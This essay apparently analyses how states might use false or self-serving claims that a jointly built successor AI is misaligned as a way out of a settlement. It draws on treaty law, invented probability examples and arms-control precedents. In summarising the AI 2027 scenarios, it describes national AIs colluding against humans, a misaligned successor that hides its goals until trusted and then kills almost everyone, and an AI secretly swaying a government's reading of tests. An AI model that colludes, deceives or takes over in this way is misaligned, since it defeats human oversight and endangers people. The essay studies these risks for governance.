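# False or Opportunistic Claims of Misalignment as a Way out of a Shared-AI Settlement

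## What is a jointly designed successor AI, and how could a state leave the settlement built on it?

A jointly designed successor AI, or shared AI, is a hypothetical system that rival states would build together to replace their separate frontier systems, meaning the most capable AI that each of them runs. The settlement is the agreement under which the states hand power to the shared AI and give up or idle their own AI capacity. No such settlement exists. The idea comes from one widely read scenario and a few essays, which treat it as a way for two great powers to stop racing without having to take each other's word for anything. If the settlement lets states restart their own systems when the shared AI turns out to have the wrong goals, a state that merely wants to leave can claim that the shared AI has the wrong goals, a problem those texts mostly don't discuss.

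### The commitment problem

War and arms racing use up resources, so there is nearly always some division of the spoils that both sides would prefer to a fight. With advanced AI, a deal could be much better for both sides than no deal. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example. Suppose the United States and China hold 10 units of resources each, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner can take nearly everything. The winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. The value of the gamble to each side is half of log 10,000 plus half of log 1, or 2 in base 10. That equals the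 value of 100 units held for certain, while an even split would give each side 5,000.

Once a deal is signed, no higher authority can punish a great power that breaks it, and neither can a rival that has disarmed. On the same numbers, the even split is worth log 5,000, or about 3.7, while a party that puts its chance of winning at p gets 4p from the gamble, so it does better to renege if p is above roughly 0.92. As Forethought points out, sanctions and a ruined reputation would not deter it if reneging gave it dominance over the states that would impose them. The commitment problem is that a rival that foresees this may refuse a deal that both sides would have liked at the time of signing. The exact threshold means little, since it assumes logarithmic values, odds that both sides agree on and certainty that somebody wins if there is no deal, but the general argument does not depend on these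 assumptions.

### Consensus-1

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, includes a way round the problem. It has two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, presses on despite warnings about its systems. By 2028 its model Agent-5 advises most of the senior people in the US government, and it persuades the military that China is building terrifying weapons. The Chinese AIs make the same case about the US in Beijing. A year later both countries are heavily armed, and their governments make a deal.

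The governments agree to end the build-up and replace both national AIs with a single "consensus" successor, an idea that comes from the AIs. The two countries' AIs then design this successor, Consensus-1, along with its hardware, and the governments understand that it will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. Under international monitoring, the United States then replaces all the chips that run Agent-5, and China goes through a similar procedure. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the joint design "impossible today". They expect it to become easy once somebody has solved alignment for superintelligent systems, because a method that holds an AI to a company's specification could also hold it to a treaty. Replacing the hardware would still be tricky, since each side has to see that the other is going through with it.

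A state could defect before the replacement is complete, but the scheme is attractive because it does not rely on either side's goodwill. Kokotajlo and colleagues give an example in which one side defects when the replacement is 30 per cent complete. The defector then has to fight both the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already runs the treaty-compliant AI and all of its adversary's infrastructure. If each country starts with 100 units of infrastructure, and if infrastructure is a fair measure of strength, the defector fights with 70 against 130. At the halfway point it would have 50 against 150. In general, if a share f has been replaced, the defector has 1 − f against 1 + f, so its position worsens with each chip replaced. Cheating in secret fares no better. Either side could hide a datacentre full of old AIs, but once most of its infrastructure runs the new chips, the treaty-compliant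 AI on them is obliged to find the datacentre and expose it.

The argument is weaker early in the exchange, and weaker still between unequal parties. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the American project has five times its rival's computing power. A country with that advantage in infrastructure would outweigh everything against it until the replacement was 40 per cent complete. It would then have 3 units left, against the 2 it had already replaced and the rival's 1. The argument also depends on the treaty-bound AI actually being bound by the treaty.

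The broader case for an AI in this role does not depend on the scenario. Strangers can sign contracts because a state will enforce them, and the American states went further and built an authority over themselves. Rival great powers have never had an authority that they would trust with the weapons needed to enforce their agreements. An AI might be the first candidate, if it came with strong guarantees that it would follow agreed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. Supporters concede that inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, does not by itself reveal how the model will behave, that one party could subtly sabotage a successor that both had trained, and that every verification tool must itself be verified. They reply that a deal needs only enough verification to beat the alternative, which may be a preemptive war or being hopelessly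 outgunned within months, and that leaders would accept some remaining doubt. That seems a fair answer to whether a state should sign, but it does not settle what the state may do about its doubts ten years later.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries share a laboratory and a base model, but not a single finished AI. Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because a country that gives up advanced AI loses its benefits for medicine, science and wealth as well as its use in weapons. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could end the race at any moment by sharing its model, but it could also build a better one in secret and share the worse one. To prevent this, they propose merging leading American and Chinese companies into the best laboratory in the world, with enough state funding that no other project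 could get ahead. The laboratory would train one base model and then fine-tune two versions of it, using further training to adjust each to one country's politics and values. The governments would split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally.

A state that left such a laboratory would take its own version of the model and about half of the machines, so it would have nothing to restart and little need for an excuse. The drawback of this freedom is that a secret rival project stays tempting for as long as the laboratory lasts, whereas Consensus-1, if it worked, would track such projects down. Separate versions also offer only limited protection, since a fault in the shared base model might appear in both.

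### The fallback clause as an exit

Under a settlement of the Consensus-1 kind, a state that wants to leave has much to gain from an excuse. The shared AI is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those the parties agreed to give it. A system that one party has secretly trained to favour its own side is misaligned, but one that makes a mistake while pursuing the agreed goals, or carries out terms that a party has come to regret, is not. A fallback clause in the settlement sets out what the parties may do if the shared AI proves misaligned. The most drastic step it could permit is reactivation, in which a state restarts the national AI capacity it had given up or idled.

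Kokotajlo and colleagues describe no fallback clause in the Consensus-1 deal, and their argument about defection suggests why one would be hard to add. The deal deters cheating because a state that has completed the exchange has almost nothing left to cheat with. A state could use a fallback clause only if somebody kept the old chips and the old model's weights, with power and engineers to run them, in a place that the shared AI does not control. But a reserve strong enough to be useful against a misaligned AI would also be useful against a sound one and against the other country, so the clause would in effect legalise the scenario's hidden datacentre.

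If the clause let a state leave when its rival failed to replace its chips, inspectors could check by counting chips. A clause about misalignment depends on the goals of a system that may be far more intelligent than the people judging it, so a state may raise an alarm (a formal claim that the shared AI is misaligned) on grounds that nobody else can check quickly. A sincere state raises the alarm because it believes the claim, while an opportunist raises it because it wants to leave, perhaps having concluded that it would now win a race. The opportunist's stated reason is a pretext even if it happens to be true. The two would look much the same from outside, because each alleges misalignment, invokes the clause and restarts its machines.

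In terms of Forethought's example, a state that has come to put its chances above 92 per cent wants to leave the deal. Without a fallback clause it has to break its word to do so, but with one it can leave while claiming to have kept its word. If a restart takes weeks and a proper inquiry takes months, the other side will restart its own systems rather than wait for the findings, and the race will resume before anyone has established whether the alarm was true. Forethought lists voiding mechanisms, the terms on which a deal lapses, among the matters that need more careful thought.

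### False alarms and missed faults

Leaving the clause out would close this exit, but it would also bind every party to the AI they had built, even if it were misaligned. A settlement can therefore fail in two ways. One is a false alarm, a claim that a sound shared AI is misaligned, even if the claimant is sincere. The other is a missed fault, real misalignment that nobody reports or that somebody reports and nobody acts on. A claimant's motive doesn't determine whether its claim is true, since an honest government may be mistaken and an opportunist may be right. If rivals dismiss an opportunist's correct claim because of who raised it, the result is a missed fault.

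*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which the jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, is misaligned and the fault goes undetected. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart had already agreed to support each other against the humans, and the successor they design inherits the distorted values of both. Monitors can confirm that the old chips are gone, but this doesn't reveal the fault, which lies in a design produced by the systems that the deal was meant to retire. Consensus-1 waits because each week without treachery increases public trust. Some people remain frightened but have few options, no government raises an alarm, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. A fallback clause would not have helped unless somebody had been willing and able to invoke it.

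An earlier episode in the same story is closer to the hard case because it involves a warning that is both true and self-interested. In November 2027 Chinese safety researchers present an argument for misalignment that frightens the country's General Secretary, and he offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. He has good reason to be afraid, but his side is also three months behind and would gain most from a pause. The Americans turn him down because they are winning, and they hardly consider his reasons.

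Kokotajlo and colleagues chose to make the story's shared AI misaligned, so the story can't be used to estimate how often real alarms would be false. They also describe much of the scenario as guesswork and decline to endorse many of the choices in either ending.

States that fear a pretext may dismiss a real finding of misalignment. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, the American government tests an OpenBrain model called Agent-4, correctly judges it more likely than not to be misaligned, and orders it shut down. A Chinese AI secretly allied with Agent-4 helps Beijing interpret the results. Most experts there remain uncertain but lean towards thinking Agent-4 is aligned, and the idea spreads that Washington condemned it for refusing to serve American dominance. The Chinese developer still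 freezes its stolen copies as a precaution. Agent-4 is one company's product and no treaty covers it, but a finding against a shared AI would surely meet at least as much suspicion if the state announcing it stood to gain from leaving the settlement.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

Real diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Pretexts were already a worry. Weeks earlier, Chinese state television had asked for a line between a "genuine security threat" and mere technological competition, as Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recounts. By mid-November, neither government had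 said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The main visible result by late November was an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi, reached in Shenzhen on 19 November, that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding is known from the US Treasury Secretary's account and appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither side has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two presidents were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

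## Why would a state allege misalignment instead of simply withdrawing?

A state may want to leave a settlement it once welcomed if its chances of winning a race have improved, as in Forethought's example. Better terms might keep it in, but perhaps not for long. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* sets out the bargaining model of war, in which each side compares its share of a peaceful division with what it would expect to win by fighting, minus its losses from the fight. Suppose two sides have split 100 units evenly, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever won. If one side's chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 per cent, what it expects from a contest rises from 40 to 70, which is more than the 50 it has now. The other side now expects only 10 from a contest and ought to offer better terms, but nothing would stop the stronger side from demanding more the next time the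 odds moved. Goldstein is writing about conflict between humans and AIs, where he expects sudden jumps in capability to repeatedly upset any bargain. The model comes from the study of wars between states, so it fits this case at least as well.

Under a settlement, the states have idled the AI systems that would otherwise produce sudden jumps in power, so any shift has to come from somewhere else. One country's chip industry might outgrow its rival's, or the rival's economy might fail. A secret breakthrough would be more dangerous. If a small team found a way to train a much stronger system on the machines held in reserve, the balance of power could shift without anyone outside the country noticing. The state could hardly give this as its reason for leaving, because the announcement would prompt its rivals to look for the same method.

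A new government may want out even if the odds have not changed, because a large minority that opposed the settlement can win a later election. According to Johnson's *Sealing Pandora's Box* (2025), the US Senate approved the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited nuclear warheads, by 95 votes to none, but approved New START, the successor signed in 2010, by only 71 to 26.

A state may also regret the deal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that today's developers are well placed to agree on a joint system because they can't yet tell who will gain from which arrangement. After ten years, each government would know fairly well whom the shared AI's goals had favoured, and the loser would think it had signed a bad deal. Joyner's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (2012) recounts a similar complaint from Iran,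 that Western powers denied it the peaceful technology it was promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post on how AIs might bind themselves in negotiations, lists the written goals of a jointly trained successor as one thing they might bargain over. For simplicity, it assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that nobody has private information. A state can use misalignment as a pretext for withdrawing only if both assumptions fail, because it must be able to break its commitment and must know something about its motives that its rival does not.

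### What the allegation adds

A state that withdraws openly has to explain why it prefers its own AI to the one it helped design. If it alleges misalignment, it can invoke the fallback clause instead, and this legal cover is useful even where no court can enforce the law. Joyner points out that a lawful exit from the NPT would deprive Western governments of the legal argument they use when asking other countries to pressure Iran. Third states would likewise hesitate to sanction a country for a restart that might be legal, especially if they thought the shared AI might endanger them too.

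A government should also find it easier to win public support by alleging misalignment. If it reopens an arms race because it expects to win, it asks the public to run a large risk for an advantage, whereas if it raises an alarm, it asks them to support self-defence against a machine. The rival may also react more slowly. It would treat an open withdrawal as the start of a race, but an alarm gives it a reason to examine the shared AI first, and the claimant's lead grows while it does so. The claimant gains this time only if the rival is undecided, because a rival that fully believes the alarm, or recognises it as a pretext, has good reason to restart its own systems at once. No state has ever made such an allegation, so the size of these advantages is guesswork.

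Alleging that the AI is misaligned also avoids accusing another state of a breach. When the United States and Russia fell out over New START, each accused the other of violations, and each then had to defend its own record. A state that makes a claim against a shared AI can instead treat its rival as a fellow victim and present the claim as a warning. That may be hard to sustain once someone asks how a jointly designed system came to have the wrong goals, since one obvious answer is that the other state sabotaged it.

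### The usual withdrawal clause

Many arms-control treaties have similarly worded clauses that let a party withdraw lawfully. Under the NPT, a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) traces this formula to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Both treaties require three months' notice to the other parties. The NPT also requires the state to notify the UN Security Council and say which events it is relying on. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a similar clause with six months' notice, according to *Article IX*, a commentary on its exit terms.

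The drafters left "extraordinary events" vague on purpose. In the 1963 talks, the Soviet Union wanted the phrase to cover nuclear tests by outsiders such as China without naming them. A few years later, the same vagueness allowed Italy and West Germany to assume that the end of NATO would free them from the NPT. Egypt wanted a stricter clause that allowed withdrawal only if someone had violated the treaty or failed to apply it, or if an outside state was supplying another with nuclear weapons. The final text left the judgment to the withdrawing state.

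Lawyers disagree about how much freedom this gives. Joyner argues that the leaver alone decides whether the conditions hold, subject only to a duty of good faith, which he describes as "sincerity and absence of pretext or subterfuge". On his reading, other states may criticise the decision but cannot overrule it. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes the jurist Schwelb, who also held that states interpret the clause for themselves but must decide in good faith. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) call the right to withdraw "qualified", and Nielsen and Simpson think the required statement arguably puts a burden of proof on the leaver. Even so, they agree that the Security Council may review the reasons but has no veto under the treaty. The law therefore forbids withdrawing on a pretext without giving anyone the power to prevent it.

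With such a clause in the settlement, an opportunist could call almost any setback an extraordinary event and withdraw. But the three-month notice period would be a problem, because a rival that can restart its AI in weeks would have time to do so. A fallback clause for misalignment would presumably allow faster action, since it makes little sense to leave a misaligned AI in charge for three months. An opportunist with a breakthrough to exploit might value that speed more than the legal cover.

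### Breach and changed circumstances

If the settlement had no exit terms, the default rules would come from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties begin, bind and end. A party may then withdraw only if the others consent, if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, or if one of the Convention's own grounds applies. A state relying on intention or an implied right must give at least twelve months' notice.

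The best-known ground for ending or suspending a treaty is material breach, which means either repudiating the treaty without legal justification or violating a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to terminate or suspend. With more parties, a state acting alone can only suspend, and only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes every party's position. According to a compilation by AALCO, the Asian-African legal consultative body, Ceylon objected in 1967, when the rule was still a draft, that it would often be hard to tell whether a breach was material. The shared AI is not a party to the treaty, so its misalignment is not in itself a breach by anyone, material or not, and a claimant that wanted to use this ground would still have to accuse a state.

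A fundamental change of circumstances looks like a more promising ground for withdrawal, but the Vienna Convention sets narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. The parties' consent to a shared AI would surely rest on its being aligned, but they could hardly claim that misalignment was unforeseen, especially if they had written a clause about it. A shift in power probably fails the last condition, since it changes how burdensome the obligations are for a state but not their extent. A state also cannot invoke a change that results from its own breach, so it could not rely on a breakthrough that came from forbidden research. Russia cited this rule, among other arguments, when it suspended New START in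 2023, and the United States rejected the suspension as illegal.

Two lesser legal grounds fit a misalignment claim no better. A state may plead an error about a fact it assumed when it signed, but not if its own conduct contributed to the error, which makes this plea difficult for a state that helped design the AI. It may plead impossibility if an object indispensable to the treaty has been destroyed or has disappeared, but a misaligned AI still exists.

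Invoking any of these grounds also starts a slow procedure. The claimant must give written notice with reasons and then wait at least three months, except in cases of "special urgency". If another party objects, they must look for a peaceful solution, and if they have not found one after twelve months, either may begin conciliation. The rival would certainly object, so a sincere claimant would spend a year or more in this procedure under an AI it believed to be dangerous. A good fallback clause would let it avoid this delay, which is a strong argument for having one, but an opportunist could use the same clause.

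### Does a harder exit make a pretext worth more?

If misalignment is the only quick and lawful ground for leaving, any state that wants to leave quickly has a motive to find it. Egypt's version of the NPT clause would have created the same kind of motive in nuclear disputes, because a state that was merely unhappy would have needed to point to a violation in order to leave. This suggests that the settlement should offer an easy, open exit, so that no state needs an excuse.

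Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would gain 30 by leaving the settlement. It would lose 50 by withdrawing openly, through sanctions, lost trust and a forewarned rival, and 20 by raising a false alarm about misalignment. The state will raise the alarm. If the drafters reduce the loss from open withdrawal to 10, it will withdraw openly instead. The state still leaves, but it no longer discredits the next alarm. To keep it in, the drafters would have to leave the loss from open withdrawal at 50 and raise the loss from alleging misalignment above 30. Sincere claimants would suffer that loss too, unless the drafters could find a penalty that falls mainly on opportunists. The value of a pretext therefore depends on the gap between the two losses, and making open withdrawal harder increases that value only if the loss from alleging misalignment stays low.

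Past treaty withdrawals partly support the argument. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, under a clause much like the NPT's, it could say openly that it wanted weapons the treaty barred. *The United States' Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* (2002) records that advocates of leaving had already argued against any treaty that "prohibits us from pursuing promising technology". But when strict rules go unenforced, a state can also leave with little penalty and has little use for a legal excuse. The Security Council did nothing when North Korea announced its exit from the NPT in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*. Ford, reviewing later proposals to deter such exits, found that the issue had "languished".

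An easy exit also defeats much of the purpose of a settlement, since a state has little reason to dismantle its own AI if its rival can leave on short notice. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agreement to build a joint system "seems significantly harder to renege on" than one to keep separate systems compatible, though it would cost much more to govern. Being hard to leave is an advantage while the shared AI is sound, but it also means that the only practical way out could be a fallback clause, with the reserve of old chips needed to use it. The parties would then have to judge claims of misalignment from states with many different motives.

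### Truth and motive

After any allegation of misalignment, the parties would have to judge both whether the shared AI is misaligned and why the claimant says it is. Neither answer settles the other. A sincere claimant may be right, or it may be wrong, perhaps because a test gave a spurious result. An opportunistic claimant may be wrong, which is what people usually mean by a pretext. But it may also allege misalignment without evidence, or without caring about the evidence it has, and turn out to be right.

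Treaty law deals mainly with motive, because good faith depends on what the state honestly believes and wants. But safety depends on whether the AI is actually misaligned, and a claim made in bad faith may still be true. A tribunal that applied Joyner's standard could therefore rightly condemn a claimant for bad faith and still leave everyone under a misaligned system.

Real governments would often fall between the two kinds of claimant. Suppose a country's safety institute reports a worrying test result in the same month that its engineers report a breakthrough. The test result frightens ministers, and the breakthrough tempts them to withdraw. They may not know themselves whether they would have raised the alarm without the breakthrough, and no archive is likely to show it. The Chinese leader in *AI 2027* who asks for a pause while his country is behind is in much the same position.

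A government that wants to leave may also convince itself that the shared AI is misaligned. It appoints testers who already distrust the AI, repeats any test the AI passes, and stops when the AI fails one. It then reports the failure sincerely, so an inquiry into its motives might clear it, but its evidence is much weaker than it looks.

### What an alarm is worth

An example, again with invented numbers, shows how the possibility of opportunism affects the credibility of an honest warning. Suppose the shared AI has a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned. Honest testing catches a fault 80 per cent of the time and wrongly reports one in a sound AI 2 per cent of the time. In 10,000 such settlements, 500 AIs would be misaligned and 9,500 sound. If every party honestly reports its test results, there will be 400 true alarms (80 per cent of 500) and 190 false ones (2 per cent of 9,500), so the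 chance that an alarm is true is 400 out of 590, or 68 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the party is an opportunist who alleges misalignment whether or not the AI is misaligned. Opportunists then raise an alarm in 1,000 of the 10,000 settlements, although only 50 of those AIs are misaligned. The other 9,000 parties test honestly, as before.

| Source of the alarm | AI misaligned | AI sound | All alarms |
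|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere claimant | 360 | 171 | 531 |
| Opportunist | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Total | 410 | 1,121 | 1,531 |

The chance that an alarm is true falls to 27 per cent (410 out of 1,531). Opportunists are a tenth of the parties but raise about two thirds of the alarms, because honest parties seldom have anything to report.

A sincere claimant knows that it is sincere, so it still puts the chance of misalignment at 68 per cent, while its rival, who can't see this, puts it at 27 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from what they know. The claimant can't close the gap by insisting on its honesty, since an opportunist would insist just as firmly. If the rival will act only on a claim that is more likely true than not, an honest warning fails because of what other states might have done in the claimant's place. An opportunist share of about 2.3 per cent is enough to reduce the chance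 that an alarm is true to even odds. Still, 27 per cent is more than five times the chance before the alarm, so the rival would be wrong to dismiss the claim outright.

Better private testing would not help much. Even if the claimant's test were perfect and every honest alarm were true, the same share of opportunists would mean that the rival could put the chance of misalignment no higher than 34 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the share of opportunists is fixed at 10 per cent. A rival would use a higher figure for a state that had just changed government or fallen out with its partners, and a higher one still if the settlement made pretexts easy to use.

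A government that keeps testing until it gets the answer it wants does comparable damage, even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose it runs up to ten tests, with independent errors and the same error rates as before, and raises the alarm if any test reports a fault. It will almost always catch a real fault, but it will also report one in about 18 per cent of sound AIs. Only 22 per cent of its alarms are then true.

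The rival's own test would change its estimate much more than the claimant's assurances. Suppose the rival puts the chance of misalignment at 27 per cent, then runs one honest test that is independent of the claimant's but has the same error rates. A reported fault would raise its estimate to about 94 per cent, and a clean result would lower it to about 7 per cent. A sincere claimant should therefore want its rival to be able to test the AI, even at the risk of being proved wrong. An opportunist with a sound AI would prefer that the rival rely on the claim alone, because the rival's test has only a 2 per cent chance of reporting a fault.

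## What happened when states left agreements by alleging a breach?

No state has yet accused a shared AI of misalignment, so the closest precedents are arms agreements that a government left, or stopped honouring, after accusing another party of breaking them. The comparison is inexact because an accused government usually knows whether the charge is true, while perhaps nobody would know whether a shared AI was misaligned. But other governments had to judge the charge and the accuser's motive together, as they would with a claim of misalignment. In four of these disputes, enough evidence has since come out to check both.

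### Germany and Locarno, 1936

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications on the left bank of the Rhine, or within 50 kilometres of the river on the right bank. Germany accepted the ban again in 1925 at Locarno, in a treaty under which Britain and Italy guaranteed its borders with France and Belgium. In May 1935 France signed a pact of mutual assistance with the Soviet Union, and Germany complained that this was incompatible with Locarno. The Office of the Historian's *Section III.—Left bank of the Rhine (Art. 42 to 44)*, a US government commentary on the peace treaty, describes the dispute that followed. Germany argued that the pact's duty to give help could apply only in a war against Germany. Its evidence was the text of the pact, which anyone could read, so the dispute was about law rather than hidden facts. Before Germany acted on its claim, France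 replied that the two treaties were consistent, and Britain, Italy and Belgium, the only other parties to Locarno, each agreed with France. Germany answered in August that it still disagreed and would return to the subject in other talks.

It could also have gone to court. Locarno came with arbitration agreements between Germany and its neighbours, and the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' court at The Hague, could hear treaty disputes. The Spectator's *The Franco-Soviet Pact* (1936) reported that in late February 1936, before any troops moved, the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, told his parliament he was ready to put the question to the Court. Germany had also signed the Court's Optional Clause, by which a state agrees in advance to let other signatories sue it. According to Hansard (1936), the record of British parliamentary debates, a minister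 told the Commons that March that the government saw no reason to think Germany's acceptance had lapsed.

On 7 March 1936 the first of some 30,000 German troops entered the zone, while German diplomats handed the other parties a memorandum declaring Germany "no longer bound by this dissolved treaty". The pact that Germany said had dissolved the treaty did not take effect until 27 March, after the French Senate approved it on 12 March.

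The League's Council met in London, heard the German envoy Joachim von Ribbentrop, and found on 19 March that Germany had broken the Versailles ban. The other four Locarno powers then renewed their offer to let Germany take its case to the Court in The Hague. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, had put a version of this offer to his colleagues on 15 March in a secret Foreign Office paper, *Germany and the Locarno Treaty* (1936). Eden told the Commons, according to Hansard, that under the offer Germany would send no more troops, build no fortifications and accept an international force in a strip near the frontier while it waited for the ruling.

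Germany rejected the whole package on 24 March. The package asked for much else, so the rejection alone proves little about Germany's view of the Court, but Germany seems to have objected to the Court itself. The Spectator understood that Hitler had forbidden Ribbentrop to agree to it. *League Council*, a dispatch in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, reports that a spokesman in Berlin said a ruling "may settle legalities" but would not change the military side. A week later Germany published a 19-point peace plan, the last point of which proposed an international court of arbitration to oversee future agreements.

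Schmitz (1936) defended the refusal in a German law journal article, *Die Londoner Tagung des Völkerbundsrates*, arguing that the dispute was really about changed circumstances and was therefore a matter for conciliators, not judges. If conciliation failed, the case would go to the League Council, where Germany no longer had a seat. That is a fair complaint about the Council, although Germany had chosen to leave the League. The complaint does not justify refusing the offer of the Court. Some neutral states thought the legal question was open. Chile abstained on 19 March because it wanted the Court's opinion before the Council said anything about Locarno. Spain's delegate thought Germany had to use Locarno's own procedures before acting on its opinion, even if it was right about the pact.

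German files later showed Hitler's intentions. *7. März 1936* (Funke, 1970), a study of Hitler's handling of the affair, quotes his talks with Ulrich von Hassell, the ambassador in Rome. On 14 February Hitler told Hassell that he had always had spring 1937 in mind, but that the right moment might have come early, with Britain ill-prepared and France divided at home. He described the French ratification as the occasion for his move, never as the reason for it. Hassell had the impression that Hitler actually wanted the pact ratified and had refused to warn Paris and London against it. On 13 January the French ambassador in Berlin had already told the state secretary at the German foreign ministry that Germany was evidently looking for an excuse to accuse France of violating Locarno and then occupy the zone.

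Yet the complaint began as a real concern. In May 1935 the foreign ministry's chief lawyer had told an internal meeting that the pact was fatal to Locarno. According to Funke, Berlin first saw the pact as a dangerous attempt to isolate Germany, and later as a welcome excuse, once Italy's war in Abyssinia had split the other powers. Nobody forced the troops out, and the Council kept postponing a further resolution until 1939, after which it did not meet again.

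### North Korea and the Agreed Framework, 2002–03

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon that could together make plutonium for bombs. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, monitored the freeze.

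In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew of a secret programme to enrich uranium, which can be used in a bomb instead of plutonium. Washington said the officials admitted to the programme, and North Korea later denied that they had. The freeze at Yongbyon was holding, and the charge did not concern it. But the Agreed Framework also committed North Korea to take steps towards carrying out an earlier declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment.

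The United States published its conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. The four-page Agreed Framework set up no body to decide disputes, so the United States did not bypass a tribunal when it made its accusation. The IAEA's board asked North Korea to explain itself and let inspectors in, but North Korea refused.

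The United States and its partners then stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea announced that it would restart Yongbyon, removed the inspectors' seals and sent the inspectors home. In January it left the NPT, and by late February 2003 the reactor was running again, about eleven weeks after the announcement. The freeze had left the equipment in place, and some 8,000 spent fuel rods were still stored at the site. North Korea extracted enough plutonium from them for several weapons and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Alarm about uranium had therefore ended the restraint on plutonium, even though North Korea was much closer to a bomb using plutonium.

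For some years the original charge looked doubtful. In February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the intelligence official responsible for North Korea, told senators that the agencies were still highly confident that the country had sought enrichment equipment, but only moderately confident that the programme was continuing. Critics of the Bush administration concluded that it had abandoned a working agreement over a guess. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon that his hosts said held 2,000 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium). They said they had started building it only in April 2009, so the hall does not prove what existed in 2002. But it was far too advanced for anyone to have built from nothing in a year and a half, and Hecker concluded that the effort must have begun much earlier.

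The allegation was broadly right, though the CIA's timetable was probably wrong. It was also welcome to some of the people who made it. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms-control official, had long opposed the Agreed Framework, and he wrote in his memoirs that the intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter it.

### The United States and the Iran deal, 2018

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to accept tight limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018. He had said the previous October that Iran had committed multiple violations, and his example was that it had twice exceeded the deal's 130-tonne limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors. The excess was less than a tonne each time, and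 Iran had sent it abroad. In May he relied more on documents that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran and that Israel had shown to the press the week before. He said they proved that Iran had lied about never having sought nuclear weapons.

Most of the documents concerned work done before 2004, more than a decade before the deal. Inspectors had been reporting since early 2016 that Iran was keeping to its commitments, and the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, repeated this the day after the United States left. The deal had a joint commission to hear complaints, in a procedure that took about five weeks and could end in a "snapback" of UN sanctions. The United States did not use it in 2018. It would have had difficulty winning there, because Trump's main objections were that the most important limits would expire and that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support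 for armed groups abroad, none of which was a breach.

He said all this openly, which makes the exit hard to classify as a pretext. His government also regarded the deal as a political commitment, not a treaty, so it needed no legal ground for leaving. The president accused the other side even though an easy exit was supposed to remove the motive for doing so, presumably because voters and allies find a breach more persuasive than a bad bargain. The easy exit may still have made the accusation less important to his case.

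The United States reimposed sanctions in August and November 2018. Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for about a year, began to exceed them in mid-2019, and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. The IAEA also found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, including one that Israel had named. In 2025 it concluded that several of these places had belonged to an undeclared programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The stolen documents had therefore pointed to real concealment, but they did not show that Iran was breaking the 2015 deal when the United States left it.

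### The INF Treaty, 2014–19

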